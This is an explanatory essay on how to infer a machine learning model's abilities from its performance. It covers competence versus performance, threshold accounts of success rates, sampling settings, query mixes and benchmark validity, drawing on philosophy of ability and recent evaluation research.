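# Competence, performance and success thresholds: how to judge what a machine learning model is able to do

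## What is the difference between being able to do a task and doing it?

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Language models, which take in text and produce text, are the best-known kind, and most of the debate about testing models concerns them. Developers, regulators and users want to know what such a model is able to do, such as whether it can pass a bar exam or help someone make a pathogen. They can observe only what the model did with the inputs they gave it. Cognitive scientists call what a system is able to do its competence (also called "ability" or "capability"), and what it does on a given occasion, judged against a standard of success, its performance. Evaluators usually infer competence from performance by crediting a model with an ability once it succeeds on enough inputs. How well the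 number of successes supports that inference depends on how performance can differ from competence.

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) uses the running example of Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He will get some wrong if he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but nobody would conclude that he had temporarily lost the ability. For Harding and Sharadin, the ability rests on features of Kevin's cognition and stays the same from room to room, while his verdicts also depend on conditions such as lighting and noise. A wrong verdict therefore does not show that he lacks the ability. Nor does a right verdict show that he has it, because he might remember seeing the same vase with its label.

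### From grammar to machines

The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) proposed that a theory of language describe an ideal speaker-listener who lives in a completely uniform speech community, knows its language perfectly, and applies that knowledge without memory limits, distraction or mistakes. Competence is the knowledge of a language, and performance is its use in actual situations. A tired English speaker may say "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" even though she knows that "keys" takes "are", and she would probably correct herself if she heard a recording. A theory of English grammar should describe what she knows. Her slip should be explained by a theory of speech, which has to cover memory and fatigue as well as grammar. Chomsky treats competence as only one of several factors that interact to produce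 what people say.

This use of the distinction was fairly modest. Linguists could use it to decide what their theory could leave out, but not to find out whether a given speaker had a given competence, and it applied only to grammar. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to abilities in general, including forgery detection.

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition uses the word "knowledge", which avoids the objection that only people know things and that anyone who speaks of a model's competence has mistaken it for a person.

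Their definition depends heavily on what counts as "ideal conditions". Everyone knows roughly what these are for Kevin: daylight, quiet and enough time. Nobody has that kind of everyday knowledge about a language model. An evaluator needs conditions that remove obstacles without doing the task for the model, and the definition alone does not identify them. Choosing whichever conditions yield the best score would not work, because a prompt that contains the answer yields an excellent score.

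### Four combinations

Ability and success can combine in four ways. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the mixed cases with two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. They also imagine a model that resembles the cheat, because it answers addition problems from a giant table of memorised sums and cannot work out a new one. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a model that resembles the anxious student. This language model has had only its basic training on text and cannot answer in the format a test requires, but it gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

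| | A person | A model |
|---|---|---|
| Able, and succeeds | Kevin spots a forgery in daylight | A network that has learned a general procedure for addition outputs 57 for 23 + 34 |
| Able, but fails | A student who knows the material fails out of anxiety | A model favours the right answer in its probabilities but cannot produce it in the required format |
| Not able, but succeeds | A student copies the right answer from a neighbour | A network with a stored entry for 23 + 34, and no way of adding, outputs 57 |
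| Not able, and fails | Someone who has never looked at porcelain guesses wrong | A program that picks its output at random gives nonsense for 23 + 34 |

Both networks output 57 for that sum, but they would respond differently to a sum that is new to both. In Millière and Rathkopf's view, the network that really adds is competent even if it uses a procedure no human uses, as long as that procedure is general enough to handle new cases.

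Researchers in human psychology recognize that both success and failure on a task can mislead us about a person's ability. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models focus almost exclusively on misleading successes. They suspect a decent motive, the wish to restrain people who too readily attribute minds to chatbots, but they regard the imbalance as a bias unless someone can justify it. Their complaint seems fair in principle. A child may fail a psychological test because she does not understand how the question is worded, as van Duijn and colleagues note, and prompt format can make a model fail in a similar way. Such obstacles, called auxiliary factors, lower performance without being part of the ability. How often each kind of error happens is a separate question, though, and someone who has mostly met models that succeed through memory or shortcuts may reasonably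 worry more about false successes.

### In general, and here and now

Even when nothing is wrong with the test, "able" can mean more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) describes two equally well-trained tennis players. One is at the service line with a racket and ball, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other is miles from any court and has no racket. Both are able to serve in one sense, but only the player on the court is able to in another. Philosophers say that both players have the general, or generic, ability to serve, but only the one on the court has the specific ability. The same difference shows in two sentences from Harding and Sharadin, "Jian can hit a homerun" and "Jian can hit a homerun on the next pitch".

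People who claim that a model can write phishing emails usually mean the generic ability, but deciding about a particular product often requires knowing the specific one. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the difference with a filter that checks everything a model produces before a user sees it. If such a filter stopped every piece of hate speech, which real filters don't, the model would keep its generic ability to write hate speech but lack the specific ability in that deployment. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. Someone who could smash the vase unwrapped still has the general ability to break it, even though she can't break it with the wrapping on. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child cares about what the model can do with the filter on, while anyone worried that the network might leak and run on someone else's computer cares about what it can do without the filter.

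A generic ability may hold only under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Simon Kittle's distinction between global abilities, which can be exercised across a wide range of circumstances, and local abilities, which can be exercised only in a narrow range. A player who can serve only on a well-kept court in still air has a local ability, and so, it seems, does a model that adds correctly only when a few worked sums precede the question. The same entry describes a very weak sense of "able", taken from Alfred Mele, in which people are able to do whatever they in fact do. In this sense, a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six, and a model is able to produce every output it has ever produced. An evaluator who asks whether a model can add is asking about a more controlled kind of ability.

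### One task taken apart

An evaluator has to make several decisions even when testing an ability as simple as adding two-digit numbers. The terms for these decisions come largely from Harding and Sharadin.

A query is one instance of the task before anyone has put it into words, for example the pair (23, 34). There are 90 positive two-digit integers, so the task has 90 × 90 = 8,100 queries if order counts. The success condition is the rule that settles whether an output counts as doing the task. For (23, 34) the output must be 57, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to accept "fifty-seven" or a paragraph of working that ends in 57. These decisions can change a result. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2023 finding by Chen and colleagues that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 appeared to have got worse at a coding task between two updates. The cause was a superficial change in how it formatted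 its code, which the success condition did not allow for.

The queries and the success condition together form the operationalisation, which stands for the ability in the test. An ability can have several operationalisations. For example, an examiner could hand Kevin a row of vases or ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. An operationalisation can also measure a different ability from the one intended. If the examiner hands Kevin only Yuan dynasty vases, his score is evidence of his ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. Similarly, a test made up entirely of sums like 23 + 34, which involve no carrying, would measure a narrower ability than adding two-digit numbers. Most operationalisations look only at outputs, but Harding and Sharadin also allow success conditions that apply to the inside of a model, such as a requirement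 that the network represent certain properties of the input while it processes it.

An evaluator has to express a query as a specific input before a model can receive it. Many inputs can express the same query, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The wording is one of the background conditions, which are everything the evaluator sets apart from the query itself. For Kevin, these include the lighting, the time he gets with each vase, and whether he may pick it up and feel the glaze. For a model, besides the wording, they include any worked examples in the prompt, the computing budget, tools such as a calculator, and the sampling settings.

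The sampling settings explain how the same input can lead to different answers. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the basic cycle: the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, the chosen token joins the end of the text, and the longer text goes back in as the new input. Harding and Sharadin divide the step more finely. The network itself yields only a score for each token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then turns the scores into probabilities, typically with the softmax function:

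P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number set outside the network. The procedure then draws a token at random according to these probabilities or, under "greedy" sampling, always takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose that after "What is 23 + 34?" a network gives the token 57 a score of 5, the token 47 a score of 3 and the token 67 a score of 2, with every other score too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the answer 57 has a probability of about 84%. This falls to about 63% at a temperature of 2 and rises to about 98% at 0.5. Greedy sampling always gives 57. The success rate, which is the share of tries that meet the success condition, therefore ranges from 63% to 100% depending on the sampling settings, even though the network and the input stay the same. Whether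 the model can add these numbers depends partly on whether "the model" means the network alone or the network together with its sampling settings.

### What the ability belongs to

The ability could belong to the trained network alone, to the network together with its prompt and sampling settings, or to the finished product with its filters, hidden instructions and tools. These can have different abilities. A product with a calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers that the bare network might get wrong, and a product with a perfect filter cannot show its users the hate speech that the network can write. In everyday talk, people treat them as the same thing. Carchidi (2024) points out in *Creative Minds Like Ours?* that a person who types a question into ChatGPT is dealing with a larger system in which the language model is one component.

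Harding and Sharadin choose the network, which they identify by its architecture (how its parts connect) and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They leave out the hardware because hardly anyone makes claims about what GPT-4 can do on some processors but not others. They also leave out the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the sampling procedure, treating both as background conditions. They exclude the tokenizer because researchers do vary it, though this may seem odd given that the network was trained with one particular tokenizer. In 2023, Mirchandani and colleagues considerably improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles by changing how the text was converted into tokens.

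The choice follows from a general rule that Harding and Sharadin call the "fixed point" perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations of the model, and to treat whatever evaluators vary as a background condition. When developers chain many calls to a network into an elaborate structure, Harding and Sharadin count the result as a new model, because the structure amounts to a change of architecture. They also count a network as a new model after fine-tuning (further training that adjusts its parameters). If a very small amount of fine-tuning produces success, however, they take this as indirect evidence that the original network already had the ability.

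The rule makes the boundary of the model depend on what evaluators vary. If they all begin to vary something they used to leave alone, it stops counting as part of the model, even though the machine has not changed. An outside tester who cannot switch off a company's filter has to count the filter as part of the model, while the company's own staff, who can switch it off, do not. One may then report that the model cannot do something and the other that it can, and both may be right. Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely a matter of convention, to be judged by its usefulness. This causes no difficulty as long as every report of an ability specifies what has the ability, such as the model with or without its filter. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether two evaluators disagree about the facts or have only drawn the boundary in different places.

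The question matters more now that language models often work inside a harness, which is van Duijn and colleagues' term for the code that builds a model's prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its progress. They note that the combined system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, adding steps of explicit reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. They compare the harness's stored records to a notebook, which some philosophers count as part of the mind of a person who relies on it. A more modest description uses Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Narrow abilities depend only on a thing's internal constitution, so two exact duplicates share them, whereas wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. On this view,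 the network has a wide ability to play Hanabi when it has a harness around it, or the network and harness together have a narrow one. Either description is acceptable, but the second doesn't imply that the network could play on its own.

An ability may also belong to a model's user. An inexperienced programmer may be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot create any by itself. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what people can do with a model from what the model itself can do.

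### Are these the right words for a machine?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "ability" only for powers that relate an agent to an action, so in this usage a machine that is not an agent has no abilities. Mere objects have dispositions, which are properties that consist in what would happen under certain conditions. A fragile glass would break if something struck it, but it may be fragile for a century without breaking. If a language model is an object in this sense, it is a kind of mistake to say it is able to add.

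Harding and Sharadin reply that people, including scientists, call non-agents "able" to do things all the time. They take these examples from Kittle: certain enzymes are not able to digest fibrous proteins, a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and physicists hoped that a detector at the Large Hadron Collider would be able to detect the Higgs boson. They call models non-agents only for convenience, and their account does not depend on this classification.

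How people talk is not a strong argument by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Reid thought in the eighteenth century that phrases such as "the wind blows" and "the sea rages" misapplied their verbs, and "able" might be misapplied in the same way. A better reply is that the doubt makes little difference to the evaluator. To test a model, she needs a property that persists when it is not being exercised, that circumstances can obstruct, and that supports predictions about new cases. A glass's fragility has all of these features. Someone who objects to the word "ability" can say "disposition" instead, and Kevin's dim room and the filtered chatbot will raise the same questions. The doubt is stronger against accounts that explain ability through what a thing would do if it tried, since a glass does not try to do anything.

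Linguists in Chomsky's generative tradition object on different grounds. Language models learn from text, which is a product of performance and reflects its writers' lapses and habits, whereas linguistic theory is about competence. Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, says that researchers have usually got round this by assuming that performance is competence plus some noise, so a system that learns performance will roughly capture competence. He finds no good reason for this assumption and argues that the two can differ arbitrarily. Carchidi adds an argument based on how people use language. What they say is appropriate to their situation without being caused by it, and they can form an unlimited number of new sentences. He argues that because no science can fully explain this, linguists are right to study only the inner system that makes it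 possible, and that people who offer a language model as a theory of human language ignore the reasons for that restriction.

Both arguments concern what networks can teach us about human language, which is a narrower question than whether a network has abilities of its own. Dupre's comparison with flight helps to show the difference. An aeroplane flies with fixed wings and an engine, while a bird flaps its wings, so the aeroplane may teach a biologist nothing about birds even though it can fly.

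Millière and Buckner argue that the goal a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system does. They call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system built to predict the next token can do nothing else. They also report evidence from tests of grammar, in which researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" to see whether the model follows the subject or the nearest noun. Modern models do well on a wide range of such tests. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other, and the models still got the agreement right when many words came between them. When Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, its agreement got worse, which suggests that the model had been using that information. These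 results don't show that people handle agreement in the same way, and Dupre could accept all of them, but they make it hard to maintain that a network trained on performance can have no grammatical competence of its own.

One part of Dupre's argument, the attack on "competence plus noise", does carry over to the testing of models. If failures were only noise, an evaluator could average them out by running more tries. But a model that always answers in the wrong format fails in the same way each time. Similarly, testing Kevin on a hundred more vases won't show how able he is if he has to look at all of them in the same dim room.

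## Why is one success or one failure not enough?

The quickest way to test whether a model can do something is to ask it once. Harding and Sharadin call this the "naive evaluation protocol" and describe it mainly to criticize it. The evaluator takes a single query, fixes the background conditions, and runs the resulting input through the model. If the model succeeds, she concludes that it has the ability, and if it fails, that it doesn't. For example, she might judge whether the model can add two-digit numbers from its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" alone. People reason similarly when they post a single brilliant or silly reply as proof of what a chatbot can do.

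### One query, one verdict

Judging a model by a single trial can go wrong in both directions, since a model can succeed without having the ability or fail despite having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anthony Kenny (1975) on an example of the first error, a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and could not do it again. In Kenny's view, the player does not have the ability to hit the bull.

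The matching case of failure is a good golfer missing an easy putt that she is able to hole. The example goes back to J. L. Austin's lecture *Ifs and Cans* (1956), which asks whether "can" always carries an unspoken "if", such as "if I had chosen". Unlike Kevin in the dim room, the golfer can miss when nothing gets in her way. Even excellent golfers occasionally miss short putts in perfectly good conditions, so her ability has to be compatible with a few such misses.

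Like the golfer, a language model that draws its tokens at random can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. At a temperature of 1, the network described earlier answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" with a probability of about 84%. If two evaluators each asked it this question once, they would reach opposite verdicts about a quarter of the time, even with the same wording and settings.

Harding and Sharadin extend the darts case with UNIFORM, an imagined model that ignores its input and picks each token from its vocabulary at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM might write anything that a real language model writes. If its vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens and 57 is one of them, there is one chance in 50,000 that its reply to the sum begins with 57. The chance that it produces one particular ten-token sentence is about one in 10⁴⁷, which is still not zero. An evaluator who took a single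 success as proof would have to say that UNIFORM could add if it happened to give the right answer. Someone who thought that a model is able to do whatever it might possibly do would have to say so even without seeing a right answer. Harding and Sharadin hold that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM.

A result can also be due to luck in the choice of query. For example, a program that outputs 57 for every input always gets 23 + 34 right. Repeating that question a thousand times would only make an evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion that the program can add, so she has to ask about other sums. Only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57, so the program is right on less than half a percent of them.

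### The threshold account

The obvious repair is to ask many questions and count. Harding and Sharadin amend the naive protocol in this way: the evaluator keeps the background conditions fixed, generates a whole range of queries, and credits the model with the ability if it succeeds on enough of them. This is the threshold account. As a formula:

M is able to do the task in B if and only if (1/n) Σᵢ s(qᵢ, B) ≥ t

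Here M is the model, B is the set of background conditions, and q₁ to qₙ are the queries. The term s(qᵢ, B) is 1 if the model meets the success condition on query qᵢ in those conditions and 0 if it doesn't, so the left-hand side of the inequality is the success rate. The threshold t is a number between 0 and 1. A model that gets 184 of 200 sums right has a success rate of 0.92, so it is able to add if t is 0.9 but not if t is 0.95.

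With t at 0.9, a golfer who holes 95 of 100 short putts has the ability, and Kenny's darts player lacks it despite his one good throw. Guessing also becomes a much smaller problem. Someone who labels vases "Ming" or "forgery" at random has an even chance of being right about one vase, but only about a 1 in 93 chance of being right about at least nine out of ten.

To apply the formula, the evaluator still has to choose the queries, the background conditions and the threshold t. If the model's output is partly random, she also has to decide how many tries it gets at each query and how to count them. Harding and Sharadin note that the right threshold depends on the ability in question. If the ability is harmful, such as writing hate speech, people may be concerned if the model does it in any situation at all. Two evaluators can accept the same rule and still disagree about a model because they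 made these choices differently.

### Success across possible situations

The threshold account closely resembles some philosophical accounts of human ability. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, discusses two from the theory of knowledge, by John Greco and Ernest Sosa. Both philosophers hold, roughly, that a person knows something when she has a true belief because of her own intellectual abilities and not because of luck. They therefore need to distinguish ability from luck, and both explain ability in terms of reliable success.

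Greco holds that people have an ability if they succeed at a high rate across a range of possible situations close to the actual one. The rate is relative to an environment and to suitable conditions. The baseball player Derek Jeter had the ability to hit baseballs even though he could not hit them in the dark or with sand in his eyes. Sosa treats abilities as dispositions and, on Jaster's reading, credits a person with an ability if she would succeed in a suitable proportion of the cases in which she is properly motivated to.

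Jaster calls her own account the "success view". It takes all the relevant possible situations in which someone intends to do a thing and asks in what proportion of them she does it. If the proportion is high enough, she has the ability. A darts player can hit the bull if he hits it in enough of the relevant situations in which he means to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate, "modal" because it covers possible situations as well as actual ones:

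modal success rate = (relevant situations in which she intends the act and does it) / (relevant situations in which she intends the act)

She distinguishes the modal success rate from a track record, which is the share of successes among the attempts someone has made. A track record is evidence about the modal success rate, but as Greco points out, good luck can make it too high and bad luck can make it too low. Someone can even have an ability without any track record. For example, a person who has never had a reason to light a match may still be able to light one.

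Which situations are relevant depends on the ability. For a general ability, Jaster holds the agent's stable features fixed, such as strength and training, and lets the surroundings vary. How high the proportion must be depends on the context in which people are speaking. A higher proportion means a greater degree of ability, so one of two competent players can be better than the other. In the full version of her view, some situations count for more than others when calculating the proportion.

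The threshold account has no condition about intention. Every query counts, whether or not the model tried to answer it, and Harding and Sharadin's own proposal is meant to correct this. Jaster also does without intentions for abilities that are not abilities to act, such as the ability to smell or to digest. She replaces the intention with a trigger, meaning something in response to which the behaviour counts as a success. Her book is about agents, not machines, but a sum in a model's input looks like a natural trigger for outputting the answer.

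Harding and Sharadin suspect that people in machine learning mostly use a looser rule than the one above. Under this rule, which they call the "orthodox analysis", a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under at least some background conditions. The rule has a clear advantage, since failure with one prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. But Jaster describes a child who cannot operate most lighters and happens to be holding one that is extremely easy to use. With that lighter, the child would light a firecracker nearly every time she meant to, so she counts as able to light firecrackers under the looser rule. In Jaster's view, the child has only a specific ability, tied to her present circumstances. She lacks the general ability because she would fail with most of the lighters she might get hold of.

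If a model does well with one prompt, an evaluator can say that it is able to do the task with that prompt, but she needs a reason to say that it is able to do the task in general. The other prompts may obstruct an ability that the model has, or the model may be able to do little without special help from the successful prompt. She can't distinguish these cases by the success rate alone, because it would be equally low in both.

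### "He did it, so he could"

Some philosophers think that a single success proves more than this. Austin, whom Jaster quotes, held that if a golfer holes a putt, then in ordinary English it follows from that alone that he had the ability to do it. Philosophers who analyse "able" as a kind of "possible" have reason to agree, since many standard logics of possibility include the principle that whatever is actually the case is possible. Kenny offered his darts player as a counterexample to that principle as applied to ability.

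The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a second example from Kenny. Given a pack of cards (face down, presumably), he is able to pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but he is not able to pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Suppose he draws a card and it happens to be red. If doing something shows that one was able to do it, then he was able to draw a red card. But this supposed ability would not have helped anyone who had asked him for a red card beforehand.

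A common reply to Austin is that "can" has more than one sense. "You can fall off the cliff", a sentence Jaster uses, warns of something that may happen given the circumstances and doesn't attribute an ability. In this circumstantial sense, as in Mele's very weak sense of "able", the darts player could hit the bull, because he did. *Adaptive abilities* (2023) describes the more robust notion of ability that interests most philosophers as including sufficiently reliable and controlled success. Austin's inference from "he did" to "he could" is then sound only for the circumstantial sense. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Matthew Mandelkern (2024) has objected to the idea that there is a separate sense of ability that requires control.

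People disagree much less once they specify whether they mean general or specific abilities. Jaster thinks it is clear that someone can succeed once without having a general ability, or fail once and still have it. The remaining disagreement is about specific abilities. Ann Whittle holds that one kind of specific ability requires being able to repeat the act reliably in the very same circumstances. Michael Fara thinks people can keep a specific ability even when they try and fail, but on a view that Jaster finds in Georg Henrik von Wright, trying and failing shows that they lacked it.

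Jaster answers that they are talking about different kinds of ability. She calls the most specific kind a particular ability. Someone has it in a given situation if and only if they intend the act in that situation and succeed. If we set aside intention, the naive protocol is therefore always right about one kind of ability, the ability to answer this query, in these conditions, on this try. But knowing whether a model has that ability doesn't help predict the next try, which is usually why people test models.

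The circumstantial sense does matter for some purposes. A company that must not send a customer even one abusive message needs to know whether its model might ever produce one. A single example would settle the question, while a hundred polite replies would be only weak evidence that the model never will.

### Evidence of the ability, or the ability itself?

People who use the threshold account can mean two things by "if and only if". They may mean that the success rate is evidence of an ability, and that t is the point where the evidence is good enough to act on. Or they may mean that having the ability consists in reaching t, so there is no further fact that the test could get wrong. Harding and Sharadin state their reliability requirement in terms of evidence. They say that, other things being equal, the more reliably a model does something, the stronger the evidence that it is able to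 do it. Jaster's account is about what ability consists in, but it concerns the modal success rate, and she treats the track record only as evidence.

It is hard to believe that an ability is just a test score. Suppose 2,000 people who know nothing about porcelain each toss a coin to decide whether ten vases are genuine Ming or forgeries. On average, about two of them will get all ten right. If the score were the ability, those two would be able to detect Ming forgeries. Given ten more vases, they would probably get about five right, and we would have to say that they had gained the ability by tossing coins and then lost it. It is much more natural to say that they never had it and that the first score was misleading evidence. An ability can also exist before there is any score. The developers of a newly trained model can sensibly ask what it is able to do before anyone has tested it.

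Jaster's modal success rate avoids both problems. Each coin-tosser would be right in only about half of the relevant possible situations, however well the first ten vases went. An untested model also has a success rate across possible situations, even though nobody has measured it. On this view, an evaluator's test is evidence for the rate, and the rate is the ability if it is high enough.

On a rival view, an ability is something inside the system, such as the computational capacity in Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence, and even the modal success rate is only evidence of it. In most cases this makes no practical difference, since a system with the right internal workings will usually succeed and one without them will usually fail.

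The two views disagree about the network with a table of memorised sums if the table covers all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. The network then gives the right answer to every two-digit sum in every relevant situation. If the ability is just a high modal success rate, the network can add two-digit numbers and no further evidence is needed. If the rate is only evidence of a general procedure, an engineer who found the table inside the network should withdraw the claim that it can add, even though its answers are the same. The dispute is partly about words, because on either view the network "can give the sum of any two two-digit numbers". But it matters in practice when someone takes the perfect score as a reason to trust the network with three-digit numbers.

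The effect of moving the threshold t depends on whether the success rate is evidence of an ability or is what the ability consists in. If an evaluator treats the rate as evidence, raising t from 0.9 to 0.95 only means that she wants stronger evidence before she concludes that a model has the ability. If the ability consists in reaching t, she has taken it away from every model with a rate in between, without changing anything in those models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about accounts on which context settles what "able" requires, namely that it seems implausible for someone's abilities to depend on the interests of whoever is talking about her. Jaster, who lets context set the standard, could fairly answer that the standard for calling someone "able" changes with context while her modal success rate stays the same, just as whether a man counts as tall depends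 on whether we are discussing jockeys or basketball players, but his height does not.

That answer assumes that the rate is the right thing to measure, which philosophers have not settled. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) maintains that we still lack an adequate account of how fallible an ability is, meaning how liable it is to fail, although he says that perhaps the most natural approach is to take the proportion of failures among the scenarios in which one tries.

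One might hesitate to equate a model's success rate with its ability, because two models with the same rate can fail in different ways. For example, suppose one model gets every two-digit sum right unless the first number is 90 or more, in which case it always fails. It fails on 900 of the 8,100 sums, so its success rate is about 89%. A second model has the same success rate, but its mistakes are scattered over all the sums without any pattern. If ability is the success rate on these sums, the two models are equally able to add. Someone who treats the rate as evidence of ability has a reason to check which answers were wrong as well as how many, and would then know not to ask the first model for 95 + 12.

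## Which inputs count, and how many tries at each?

The success rate in the threshold account is an average, and it depends on the evaluator's choice of queries, wordings and tries. Let w(q) be the share of the test that she gives to query q, and let p(q) be the model's chance of success on a single try at q, averaged over the wordings she uses. Adding up over all the queries gives the success rate to expect:

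expected success rate = Σ w(q) × p(q)

The evaluator alone chooses the shares w(q), and p(q) depends partly on how she words the questions. By changing either, she can move a model across a fixed threshold. Averaging over more tries brings the observed rate closer to the expected one, but combining the tries in another way gives a number with a different meaning.

### The mix of queries

Suppose a model gets 90% of two-digit sums right when no digit carries from the units to the tens, as in 23 + 34, but only 40% when one does, as in 27 + 38. Three evaluators each test it on a different mix of these sums, using the same threshold of 75%.

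| Share of sums without carrying | Calculation | Success rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% | 50% | Not able |
| 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% | 65% | Not able |
| 80% | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% | 80% | Able |

The evaluators agree about the model, the scoring and the threshold, and none has made a mistake. The model passes whenever at least 70% of the sums are easy.

Testing the model on all 8,100 sums gives every pair of numbers the same weight, but hardly anyone meets every pair equally often. Nothing carries from the units in 55% of these sums, so the model would score 67.5% and fail. In a shop where every price ends in 9, adding two prices always involves carrying, so the model would be right about 40% of the time. It would be right about 90% of the time in a quiz that awards points in tens, where nothing ever carries from the units. The 40% figure assumes that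 sums of numbers ending in 9 are no harder for the model than other sums with carrying.

A model's chance of getting "a two-digit sum" right isn't fully defined until someone specifies how often each kind of sum comes up. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. An insurer estimating the chance that a man will live to eighty gets one figure from the records of men his age, another from those of smokers, and a third from those of cyclists. The man belongs to all three groups, and the records don't show which figure to use for him. Jaster's modal success rate has the same problem, since a proportion of relevant situations depends on which situations are relevant and how much each one counts.

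No mix of inputs is the natural one for addition. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) make this point about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They argue that a model's average score on a set of maths questions equals its ability to answer maths questions only if that ability is simply performance on that exact distribution of questions, and that evaluators rarely defend this assumption.

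If we know how a model will be used, we know what mix of inputs to test it on. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that will classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and will mostly be given reviews of romantic comedies. Its test should contain a high proportion of such reviews. They add that for someone with other plans for the model, the same test would be evidence only of a more specific ability, something like classifying reviews of romantic comedies.

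This works less well for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses for any one of them to determine the mix of inputs. The mix can also change in response to the model. If the shop's staff notice that the model makes mistakes when it has to carry, and start doing those sums on a calculator, its success rate goes up even though it has not got better at adding. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the queries that suit that purpose, whatever most users ask.

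When the evaluator doesn't know the mix, she can report the rate for each kind of query separately. Anyone who has the figures 90% and 40% can work out the success rate for their own mix, which they could not do from 65%. She has to know that carrying matters, though, and for most abilities nobody has an equally good idea of which feature to sort the queries by. (Ordering queries by difficulty, which a later section discusses, is a more ambitious form of the same idea.)

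### Whether the queries stand for the ability

The queries in the addition example were all two-digit sums, but it is often less clear whether a test's queries belong to the ability being tested. This is a problem of construct validity, the extent to which a test's scores are evidence for claims about what it is supposed to measure. Kevin's test with Yuan vases had this problem, and even a perfectly random choice of vases would not have solved it.

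*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition of validity from educational testing, where it is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. A test can therefore be valid for one use and not for another. The paper's example of a threat to validity comes from benchmarks that check whether a model favours sentences expressing a stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues had found that some of these sentences were true, such as one saying that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim, so a model could favour them because it has learned facts rather than stereotypes.

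Ecological validity is the part of construct validity that concerns how closely a test resembles real use. For a machine learning model, Harding and Sharadin say it depends on how similar the evaluation is to the deployment. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with large, awkward numbers of the kind an engineer's measurements tend to produce.

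Evaluators can't observe an ability directly and compare it with the score, so they have to check validity indirectly. One way is to see whether a test agrees with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agrees less with tests of different abilities (divergent or discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this for 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured, such as reasoning or bias, then ranked 53 models on each benchmark and calculated how closely the rankings matched.

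Safety benchmarks in the same group often agreed only weakly, which may mean that their makers use a word like "bias" for different things. Rankings from capability benchmarks often matched as closely between groups as within them, so a "knowledge" benchmark might order the models much as a "reasoning" benchmark did. Desai and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks may not be measuring distinguishable things. They may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't show it, because if developers who improve a model's reasoning usually improve its knowledge as well, valid tests of the two abilities will rank the models similarly.

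Their result for one benchmark, BBQ, is harder to explain away. BBQ is meant to reveal social bias through multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. This makes sense, because a model that misreads a scenario will choose the wrong answer whether or not it is biased. It is also a practical problem because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure companies report when they release a model.

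### How benchmark makers choose

Bean and colleagues reviewed how researchers build such tests. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. The researchers checked the model's judgement against human labels on 50 articles. Finally, 29 expert reviewers examined the remaining articles by hand and kept 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

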